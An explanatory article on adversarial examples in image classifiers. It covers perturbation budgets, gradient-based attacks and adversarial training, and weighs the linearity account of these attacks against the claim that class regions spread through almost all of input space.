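# Adversarial examples and learned features: how large the regions that fool neural networks are, and what that means for robustness

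## What an adversarial example is, and four meanings of "large"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person would still classify it correctly. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, which the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now labelled it "gibbon" with high confidence (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

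Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that by 2004 researchers had shown how to fool the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They produced an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Many of those altered images also fooled other networks trained separately, an effect now called transfer.

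Researchers still disagree about why these inputs exist. Some think they fill large connected regions rather than being isolated accidents, and some think the regions are a byproduct of the features (patterns in the data) that a network learns to rely on. The claim about size is hard to judge because "large" has at least four meanings here, and a region can be large in one sense and tiny in another.

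### Regions, boundaries and budgets

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. That makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every possible image of that format is therefore a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, called the input space.

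Almost all points in the cube look like television static, and natural photographs occupy only a thin part of it. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" label, so it gives static one of its ten labels too. In effect, it divides the whole cube into ten regions, one per label. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, and an adversarial example lies a short distance across it from an image the model labels correctly.

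The perturbation δ is the change added to the image x, which gives the altered image x + δ. The budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed, usually measured in one of two norms. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of all 3,072 squared changes. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), sets the usual CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm.

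The budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by eight of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the full range. That sounds tiny, and for any one value it is. But if all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74,

which is about three and a half times the Euclidean budget of 0.5. On a larger image, of 224 by 224 pixels and so 150,528 values, even half the change per value (4/255) adds up to a length of about 6.1. For comparison, two points drawn at random from the CIFAR-10 cube lie about 22.6 apart, so 1.74 is still a short trip.

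Neither budget contains the other. Changing a single value by 0.5 uses exactly the whole Euclidean budget, but it is nearly sixteen times the maximum-norm budget. A claim that a model is robust, or that an adversarial region is close, therefore means little without a stated norm.

Definitions of "misclassified" also vary a little. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three: the model's answer on the altered image differs from its answer on the original, from the true label of the altered image, or from the true label of the original. The three nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. In theory, though, they can differ. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the second definition, but it can have them under the other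 two if a small change alters the true label. Some proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable depend on the choice of definition.

### How a gradient finds an adversarial example

Training adjusts a network's internal weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The tool for this is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker uses the same tool with the roles swapped: hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the image. The result is 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, and the sign of each tells the attacker whether raising or lowering that value makes the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by exactly ε in its harmful direction, in a single step:

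x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of this kind. After each step, it moves any value outside the budget back to the limit and recomputes the gradient. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the attack from up to 100,000 random starting points around the same image, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that gradient attacks would seldom find an example with a much higher loss.

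Whether a change to an image fools a network depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of only 0.058 per pixel to get every training image misclassified. Random noise of almost twice that strength, 0.1, caused no errors.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each step of training, an attack perturbs the training images as harmfully as the budget permits, and the network then learns from the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem in two layers:

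minimise over the weights: the average over images of [ the maximum over allowed δ of the loss at x + δ ].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training.

Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, ideally the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this exactly is intractable even for very small networks, so evaluators run several strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The published figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), an ordinary network scores 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) scores 93.6% on clean images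 and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, while the best ordinary model scores 99.5% on clean images.

### What "large" can mean

One meaning is extent, or whether the points near one that fools the model also fool it. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to hit by random sampling. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this description by moving along the gradient-sign direction and checking the model's label. Past a certain distance, the wrong label appeared and then held over a wide stretch. When a region has extent, an attacker doesn't need the exact perturbation that a pocket would require.

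A region can also be large in the sense that it extends in many independent directions. This is measured by the number of mutually perpendicular perturbations of one image that are within the budget and each fool the model. These perturbations span the adversarial subspace. Their number gives the dimension of that subspace but not the volume of the region, just as a speck of dust and a room both have three dimensions but very different volumes.

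"Large" can also mean a large share of volume, but the volume has to be specified. It may be a small ball around one image, in which case the share is the chance that random noise of that size fools the model. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, found this share far too small to estimate by drawing random points from a Euclidean ball and counting how many fool the model. The volume can also be all of input space. Images within 8/255 of a given photograph make up less than one part in 10^3693 of that space, so the region around the photograph would be negligible by this measure even if every one of them fooled the model.

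The last meaning is nearness, the distance from a typical input to the closest point of the region. Robust accuracy measures nearness, because an image counts as a failure if even one point within the budget fools the network. Olivier and Raj imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Its robust accuracy would be 0%, the same as with no defence, even though the volume of the adversarial regions would have fallen a hundredfold.

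The inputs a classifier gets wrong can have zero volume and still lie arbitrarily close to every input. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative and errs only on the rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so random testing would not reveal the errors. Yet every number on the line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin object to this as an account of real networks because nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

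Real networks show a milder version of this. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 images of pure noise to a CIFAR-10 network. For 93.4% of them, the network gave some class a probability above one half. Nearly half of these false positives were "frog" and none were "airplane", but taking one gradient step from a noise image towards "airplane" succeeded about a quarter of the time. The airplane region was too small a part of the noise to appear in the sample, yet much of the noise was within one step of it.

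In high dimensions, it is normal for nearly every point on a sphere to lie in or close to a region that covers only half of it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a hemisphere in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* On an ordinary globe, widening a hemisphere by a twentieth of the radius raises its share of the surface from 50% to about 52.5%. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same widening raises it to about 99.7%.

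A room 5 metres long, 4 wide and 3 high shows how these meanings differ. A sheet of paper a tenth of a millimetre thick, stretched from wall to wall at mid-height, has great extent and runs in two of the three directions, but it fills only one part in 30,000 of the room. Thirty such sheets, hung one every 10 centimetres, still fill only a thousandth of the room, yet no point in it is more than about 5 centimetres from paper. A solid block 2 metres on a side, pushed into a corner, fills 13% of the room and leaves the opposite corner 3.7 metres away. The block is more than a hundred times larger than the thirty sheets by volume, but much smaller by nearness.

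Something similar happens at the scale of a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a tenth of the Euclidean budget, so that a perturbation aimed straight at it easily fools the model. By a bound in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), the share of the ball beyond such a boundary is at most ½ × (1 − 0.1²)^(3072/2), or about one part in ten million, so random noise would almost never land there. That region is still a single connected piece, and a lemma in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) shows that as many as 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations reach it.

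Some researchers believe that real networks have roughly that combination. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the adversarial examples shared by two digit-reading networks span about 25 dimensions, and they also describe such examples as occupying "a negligible fraction of the entire input space". By contrast, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the set of inputs an ordinary network confidently assigns to a single CIFAR-10 class "fills up nearly all of image space". By their measurements, this set spreads over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions.

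If that phrase referred to volume, it could not hold for all ten classes. "Confidently" here means with a probability above 0.9, so no input can belong to two of the sets, and ten sets that don't overlap cannot each fill nearly the whole cube. The claim makes sense if it is about directions and nearness. It also concerns a whole class region, sampled by starting from noise anywhere in the cube, whereas the older work looked at fooling points within a fixed distance of a correctly classified image. Researchers still disagree about why small perturbations succeed. One explanation is that thin regions happen to run close to each natural image. The other is that class regions are so spread out that every image, natural or not, is close to all of them.

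## The view that near-linear networks produce broad adversarial regions

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial pockets to the rational numbers among the reals. They explained the pockets only briefly, saying they suspected that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks made them possible. A function that bends sharply enough can change from the right answer to a wrong one and back within a tiny distance. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) calls this the high non-linearity hypothesis.

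If adversarial examples lie in small pockets, those regions are close to ordinary inputs but have little extent, so slightly nudging an adversarial example should usually restore the correct label. Separately trained networks should also have pockets in different places. But adversarial examples do transfer between networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues asked why several highly non-linear models would mislabel the same unfamiliar points, often with the same wrong class. They proposed a nearly opposite cause, that networks behave too much like linear functions.

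### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the score, and the classifier picks one class if the score is above a threshold and the other class if it is below. Write w for the list of weights, x for the image and δ for the perturbation. Then

w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ.

The perturbation δ adds w · δ to the score, regardless of the image. If the perturbation's maximum norm is limited to ε, an attacker gets the largest increase by moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

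Take an image with 3,072 values and a weight vector of length 1 whose entries all have the same size. Each weight is then 1/√3072, or about 0.018, with a plus or a minus sign. At the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314 per value:

- a change aligned with the weights shifts the score by 3072 × 0.0314 × 0.018 ≈ 1.74;
- a change with random signs mostly cancels itself out, and typically shifts the score by √3072 × 0.0314 × 0.018 ≈ 0.03.

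Because the weight vector has length 1, these numbers are also distances towards the decision boundary. The two perturbations are equally large in either norm, so the attacker gains a factor of about 55 from direction alone. That factor is the square root of the number of values in the image, so it would be about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

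An attacker who gets only 55% of the signs right still shifts the score by about 0.17, more than five times the typical effect of random signs. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues hold that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. The perturbation only has to point somewhat along the gradient and be long enough. Under this account, adversarial examples occupy "broad subspaces", meaning that they cover large regions and many directions work, and they can transfer between two models whose weights are only roughly similar.

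Engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. The most common part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of ReLUs is therefore made of linear pieces, though it is not linear as a whole. The fast gradient sign method treats the whole network as one linear piece, using the gradient at the image as the weights. If the network is close enough to linear, one step should fool it.

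Goodfellow and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, the attack made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test digits. A maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Perturbations of this size are easy to see, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced an error rate of 87.15% with a budget of 0.1 in rescaled pixel values.

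Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a much less linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near certain stored points and has low confidence elsewhere. The same attack on MNIST gave a shallow RBF network an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence in those errors was just 1.2%. This supports the linear account. RBF networks are less useful, though, because their units handle ordinary variation in the input poorly. Goodfellow's team also tried to train deeper models with enough of this kind of non-linearity to resist attack, but the models fitted even their training data poorly.

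The transfer test gave a less clear result. Goodfellow and colleagues tested other models on adversarial digits made to fool the maxout network. When both models erred, a linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. The gap fits the idea that networks share roughly linear behavior. But with nine wrong digits to choose from, chance agreement would be around 11%, far below the RBF network's rate. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to a linear component in the RBF network itself. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so different models confuse them in similar ways.

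### Why the neighbours of an adversarial example also fool the network

The same linear model explains why an adversarial example stays adversarial after further disturbance. Suppose an attacker has pushed an image 0.1 past the boundary, and someone then adds random noise of Euclidean length 1, twice the usual limit for a Euclidean attack. Almost all of that noise runs parallel to the boundary, and the part that runs across it is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018. To bring the image back, the noise would have to move it more than five times that far toward the boundary, which happens less than once in ten million tries.

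A clean image 0.1 short of the boundary resists noise for the same reason. So two points 0.2 apart can each be the centre of a ball of radius 1 in which nearly every point shares the centre's label. The balls hardly overlap, because in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface and close to any flat cut through its centre. The share of the local volume that the adversarial region fills therefore depends on where one measures it, and ranges from close to zero around the clean image to close to one around the adversarial example.

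Training on random noise is also a poor defence, because the noise has zero average effect on the score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by 0.25, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled it on 86.2% of test digits. A network trained on perturbations chosen using the gradient had an error rate of 17.9% on such attacks.

The calculation can also be reversed to find the distance to the boundary from the error rate on noisy images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 3,072 values, which typically moves an image a distance of 5.54. If a linear model gets 1% of these noisy copies wrong, its boundary must lie about 0.23 from the clean image, more than twenty times closer than the copies. Ford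 and colleagues then tested several networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the linear prediction. The network with adversarial training differed most from the prediction, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

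For one picture of a panda, the rate of "miniature poodle" errors under noise was a fair guide to the distance to the poodle boundary, but not to the nearest boundary of any class. At a noise length of about 31, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at just 0.024, where the network labelled the picture "indri", a kind of lemur.

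### Maps of the region around an image

Warde-Farley and Goodfellow examined the shape of these regions more directly in a 2016 book chapter, *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*. They took two-dimensional cross-sections of input space, each centred on an image. *DeepAdversaries* (2021) describes one axis as following the adversarial direction and the other as perpendicular to it. Colouring each point by the network's label produces a church window plot, named after stained glass.

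A linear network would produce a straight edge across the adversarial axis of these plots, with a solid block of the wrong class beyond it. If adversarial examples lay in pockets, the plots would instead show specks of wrong colours scattered through the correct one. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces a set of the plots, made with a CIFAR-10 network and many randomly chosen images. Their edges are roughly straight, and moving along the random axis changes little. Goodfellow's lecture slides, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), set these plots beside cross-sections along random directions, under the caption "Adversarial examples are not noise".

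Ford and colleagues drew a different kind of slice, which passes through a clean image, an error found with random noise and an error found with an attack. In the slices they highlight, both errors lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge, and the attack's error is distinguished only by being closer to the clean image. Other slices in their appendix are more complicated.

Plots of this kind are good evidence of how far a region extends but weak evidence that its boundary is flat. Each slice shows only two directions out of 3,072, and a random axis is badly suited to finding curvature. If a boundary bends sharply but only along fifty directions, a random direction has on average about 1.6% of its squared length in those fifty, so a slice along it would show about 1.6% of the bend. Slices along chosen directions look different. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows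 some near a single image with a strongly curved boundary and others with a flat one, while in most random slices the boundary is far away. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, likewise measured more curvature along adversarial directions than along random ones.

### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

Tanay and Griffin objected that the image's own score grows with the number of pixels just as the perturbation's effect on it does, so the ratio between the two stays the same. They checked this by training linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, once at the usual 28 by 28 pixels and once with the digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, Tanay and Griffin needed perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large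 ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the digits were no easier to attack with more than fifty times as many pixels.

They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained linear classifier ignores the noise and gives equal weight to each of the 5,000 pixels on the right. With weights scaled to length 1, a change of 8/255 per pixel shifts its score by about 2.2, more than in the CIFAR-10 example, but the images lie about 35 from the boundary. To cross it, an attacker has to turn the right half past mid-grey, and by then a person would also be unsure of the class.

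The MNIST perturbations that fool linear classifiers are also visible, and Tanay and Griffin point out that a person can interpret them by looking. They look roughly like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. Perturbations against deep networks on photographs, by contrast, look like fine-grained noise. An explanation that starts from linear classifiers therefore has to explain why the effect is much stronger in deep networks than in the linear cases meant to illustrate it.

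The objection about ratios holds only if the weights line up with what the image shows, as they do for enlarged digits. Only then does the image's own score grow as fast as the perturbation's effect. If the signs of the weights are mostly unrelated to the visible picture, the image's contributions mostly cancel, as random noise does, and the aligned perturbation's effect exceeds the image's score by more as the number of pixels grows. Tanay and Griffin are right that high dimension and linearity alone don't determine whether a classifier is vulnerable. Its vulnerability also depends on which weights training produces.

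### How far from linear real networks are

On a truly linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation of the allowed size in one step. On real networks, taking more steps helps considerably. *DeepFool* (2015) introduced an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the predicted decision boundary. In tests, the attack found smaller perturbations more reliably than earlier methods, and the paper warned that imprecise attacks can give a misleading picture of robustness. That warning is relevant to the 17.9% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues reported after adversarial training, because they measured it with a single-step attack.

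Single-step attacks have a similar weakness when used for training. A network can learn to curve its loss near each training image so that the gradient there points the wrong way. It then resists single-step attacks, but a multi-step attack can still fool it. According to *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), careful tuning or added stabilisation has brought single-step training close to multi-step training. One stabilisation method, GradAlign, penalises changes in the gradient's direction within the perturbation budget, which imposes the near-linearity assumed in the original account.

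Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the near-linearity assumption. A ReLU network is exactly linear between the points where one of its units switches on or off, and their algorithm finds every such point along a straight line through input space. They applied it to the line from a test image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart. If both ends lay on the same linear piece, the line would contain no switches. They found many switches, generally more than on a line of equal length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 in one set of tests.

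Many small kinks could still add up to a nearly straight slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the way. The average difference was more than 250%. For comparison, a proof in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers convolutional networks with random, untrained weights. With high probability, such a network's score is at most a constant a, its gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient for that distance therefore lowers the score by at least 2a/C × 2C/3, or 4a/3, which is enough to flip the answer. The gradients in the trained networks changed by several times their original size, more than the one third this proof allows.

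Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the core assumption of the linear explanation. They have ruled out the version in which an image and its adversarial example share a linear piece, or in which the gradient stays constant between them. The 250% difference in the gradient is harder to interpret, because a gradient that kept its direction and grew to three and a half times its length would also differ from the original by 250%, and it would only make the attack succeed sooner. A single-step attack needs the slope along its path to stay mostly harmful, and the high error rates show that it often does.

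Measurements on newer systems fit the linear view better, at least over short distances. *Semantic Router* (2025) compared the internal image features of models that take both images and text with a linear approximation around a given perturbation. The approximation was off by 16% at a step size of 2, and the error reached 85% for one model, Qwen, at a step size of 50. However, those steps were in the direction of an ordinary image, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found the most kinks in the direction of an attack.

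### Steepness rather than linearity

Near the data, networks trained for robustness are more linear than ordinary ones, although Goodfellow and colleagues expected that robust models would have to be less linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the same change in input crosses up to five times fewer linear pieces in these networks, and Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary.

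An attacker can change a linear model's output by at most the perturbation budget times the sum of the absolute weights, so the damage depends on how steep the function is. A function that stays constant around an image is linear there, but no attack within that range can change its output. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear classifier can't be constant around every training image and still give different outputs for different images. A deep network can come close to doing this by staying nearly flat around each image and changing quickly between images. Such a network is close to linear within the budget and very non-linear over longer distances.

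The linear account describes adversarial regions better than it explains them. The straight edges in the cross-sections, the success of single-step attacks and the arithmetic of noise are all evidence against scattered pockets, and Paiton and colleagues reach the same conclusion by measuring in many directions at once. But the arithmetic takes the weights as given. It doesn't explain why training produces weights that let an invisible change outweigh everything a person sees in the picture, when training on the black-and-white images of Tanay and Griffin produced weights that don't. They propose that the decision boundary can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies close to the data.

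## The view that each class region spreads through almost all of input space

Goodfellow's team and their critics all start from a photograph and ask why the decision boundary passes so close to it. Salvatore and colleagues start from random points in the cube of possible images, which look like television static, and measure how far each one has to move before a network confidently classifies it as a cat. For an ordinary network, the points have to move very little, and the same is true for every other class. If they are right, a photograph of a dog has no special weakness. It is close to the cat region because every image is, so an attack only has to move it a short distance.

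Several impossibility proofs also rely on high dimension, but they use the dimension of input space, which nobody can reduce. Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the dimension of the class regions, which depends on training. They conclude that networks will stay easy to fool until those regions become as low-dimensional as the sets of images that people recognise.

### Sampling what a network is sure of

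The perceptual manifold of a class is the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9:

PM(c) = { x in the cube : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

Nobody can list such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues sample it. They start with a noise image, drawing each of its 3,072 values independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. They compute the gradient of the log-probability of "cat" with respect to the image, take a step in the direction that increases it, and reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. They repeat this until the probability passes 0.9, save the image, and start again from new noise. This is in effect an adversarial attack on noise that allows changes as large as the cube permits. A million runs give a million sample points.

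The next job is to count the directions in which the cloud spreads. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D of the cloud's covariance matrix are its variances along D perpendicular axes, and the participation ratio combines them:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If the cloud has the same variance along k axes and none along the rest, the ratio is k. Uneven variances lower the ratio. For example, three axes with variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is along one axis. The ratio reaches its maximum, D, when the cloud spreads equally in every direction.

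The paper's other measure uses short distances. It divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the points lie evenly on a d-dimensional surface, the chance that this ratio exceeds a number μ is μ^(−d). Half the ratios should therefore exceed 1.035 when d is 20, but only 1.0014 when d is 500. Fitting this curve to the data gives an estimate of d. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) explains that with few samples in many dimensions, most points can each be separated from all the others by a hyperplane, so the points no longer have the local geometry that the method relies on. Salvatore and colleagues treat their nearest-neighbour estimates as lower bounds, and the estimates were still rising at a million samples.

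### Thousands of dimensions against ten

On CIFAR-10 they sampled all ten classes of a WideResNet-28-10, a standard image network with no defence against attacks. The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the network's class regions and about 10 for the photographs in a class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the regions and about 20 for the photographs.

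The gap is wider for larger images. For ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes, the class regions had participation ratios above 130,000 out of 150,528 at a slightly lower confidence threshold of 0.8. The photographs in a class had a ratio of about 20.

OpenAI's CLIP model learned from pictures and their captions instead of a fixed list of labels. It turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match. A photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 against "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6 to ensure a strong match, so most cat photographs fall outside CLIP's cat region as they define it. With 32-by-32 images, the regions for "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck" had participation ratios of about 2,650. At CLIP's full input size,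 the ratios for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" exceeded 135,000. A control prompt of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", gave a region just as large, and all the samples looked like static.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, the ordinary one and 17 that had undergone some form of adversarial training. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional class regions. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio averaged about 250, still about 25 times the figure for photographs.

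The squared Euclidean distance from a random starting image to the point where gradient ascent ended also rose, from close to zero for the ordinary network to about 600 for the regions with the fewest dimensions. The average between two random images is 512. These distances are upper bounds, since gradient ascent may not find the shortest route. When Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs and used "truck" as the target class, the distances were slightly shorter than those from random images but closely tracked them. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends in dimension and distance.

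Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) had earlier found similarly high dimensions in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, using random flat slices through input space rather than starting from static. Two flat surfaces of dimensions a and b in a D-dimensional space generally meet if a + b is at least D, as two planes in a room do. So if a random slice of dimension a reliably meets a class region, that region behaves like a surface of dimension at least D − a.

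For each target class, they took a training image from another class, laid a random slice through it, and searched the slice for a point where the network gave the target class a probability of 50%. On CIFAR-10, a slice of fewer than 72 dimensions was enough to find such a point for every class of a standard network, which puts the effective dimension of each class region above 3,000. The choice of starting images did not affect the result.

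### The ellipsoid model

A simplified calculation relates the dimension of a class region to its distance from a random point x in the cube. Suppose the region is a solid ellipsoid of dimension d, centred on another random point c in the cube.

Each coordinate of a random point has a variance of 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference x − c has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. Split that difference into two perpendicular parts. One part lies in the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The ellipsoid cannot reach into them at all, so they contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. The other part lies in the ellipsoid's own d directions and has a length close to √(d/6), with little variation when d is large. Salvatore and colleagues replace the ellipsoid here with a ball whose radius R is the root mean square of its semi-axes. If √(d/6) is less than R, the point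 is already inside as far as these directions are concerned. Otherwise it sticks out by the difference. Together:

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

They draw the semi-axes evenly from between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. In 3,072 dimensions the formula then gives:

| Dimension of the region | Out of reach, (D − d)/6 | Sticking out | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
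| 10 | 510.3 | 0 | 510 |
| 250 | 470.3 | 0 | 470 |
| 1,500 | 262.0 | 0 | 262 |
| 3,060 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 13 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11.2 | 11 |

The paper's text gives about 50 for the full-dimensional case, not 11. The lower figure comes from replacing the ellipsoid with a ball, which averages the axes and hides the fact that a random point lies outside the ellipsoid mainly along its short axes. An exact calculation with the same semi-axes gives about 52, so 50 is the better figure for the model.

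Both numbers are too large to describe a real attack. The usual budget of 8/255 allows a squared length of at most about 3.0, and within it attackers fool the ordinary network on every test image. In the model, they could not move a typical image into the region even if the region had all 3,072 dimensions. The model shows why each extra dimension brings a region closer to everything else, but it is a poor guide to how close the regions of real networks come. The measured distances for the ordinary network are much smaller than the model's.

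### From dimension to volume

Salvatore and colleagues argue that because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, a 3,060-dimensional region must fill nearly all of image space. But ten regions that cannot overlap fill, on average, at most a tenth of it each. On ImageNet the average is at most a thousandth, although every region they measured there had an estimated dimension above 130,000.

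Strictly speaking, all these regions have the full 3,072 dimensions, even those of the most robust networks. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so any image with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of images that also exceed 0.9. The difference between 3,060 and 250 therefore reflects how evenly the samples spread and doesn't measure the region's volume.

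A classifier could look only at the red value of the top left pixel and divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal parts, one per class. Each class region would then be a slab with a tenth of the cube's volume and a participation ratio of 3,071. Shrinking each slab to a flat sheet would reduce its volume to zero but leave its participation ratio at 3,071. The set of all images in which twelve chosen values equal exactly one half also has no volume, and its participation ratio is 3,060, the same as the real network's. A random image lies at an average squared distance of 1 from this set, closer than in the ellipsoid model.

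The ellipsoid model greatly overestimates the volume of the class region. Salvatore and colleagues chose the semi-axes so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid would have roughly the volume of the ordinary network's class region, which they also treated as an ellipsoid. But an ellipsoid with those axes has about 10^275 times the volume of the entire cube, and the region lies inside the cube. The spread of samples from a set doesn't determine the set's volume.

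The sampling method raises a further doubt. Static has the same variance in every direction, so its true participation ratio is the maximum, 3,072. If the climb to 0.9 moves each image only a little, the finished samples will inherit that spread whatever shape the region has. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, make it possible to check how much of the result comes from the static alone. They show that a limited number of samples biases the participation ratio downwards. When every pixel is included, the relation is approximately

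1/measured ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/true.

A million images of pure static, without any network, would therefore have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size. The ordinary network's class regions had a ratio of about 3,060. At ImageNet size, static would have a ratio of about 130,800, and the published figures are "over 130,000" for ResNet-50 and more than 135,000 for CLIP. These three ratios are close to those of static alone. CLIP's regions for 32-by-32 images have a ratio of about 2,650, clearly below that of static, which suggests that the climb changed the spread there.

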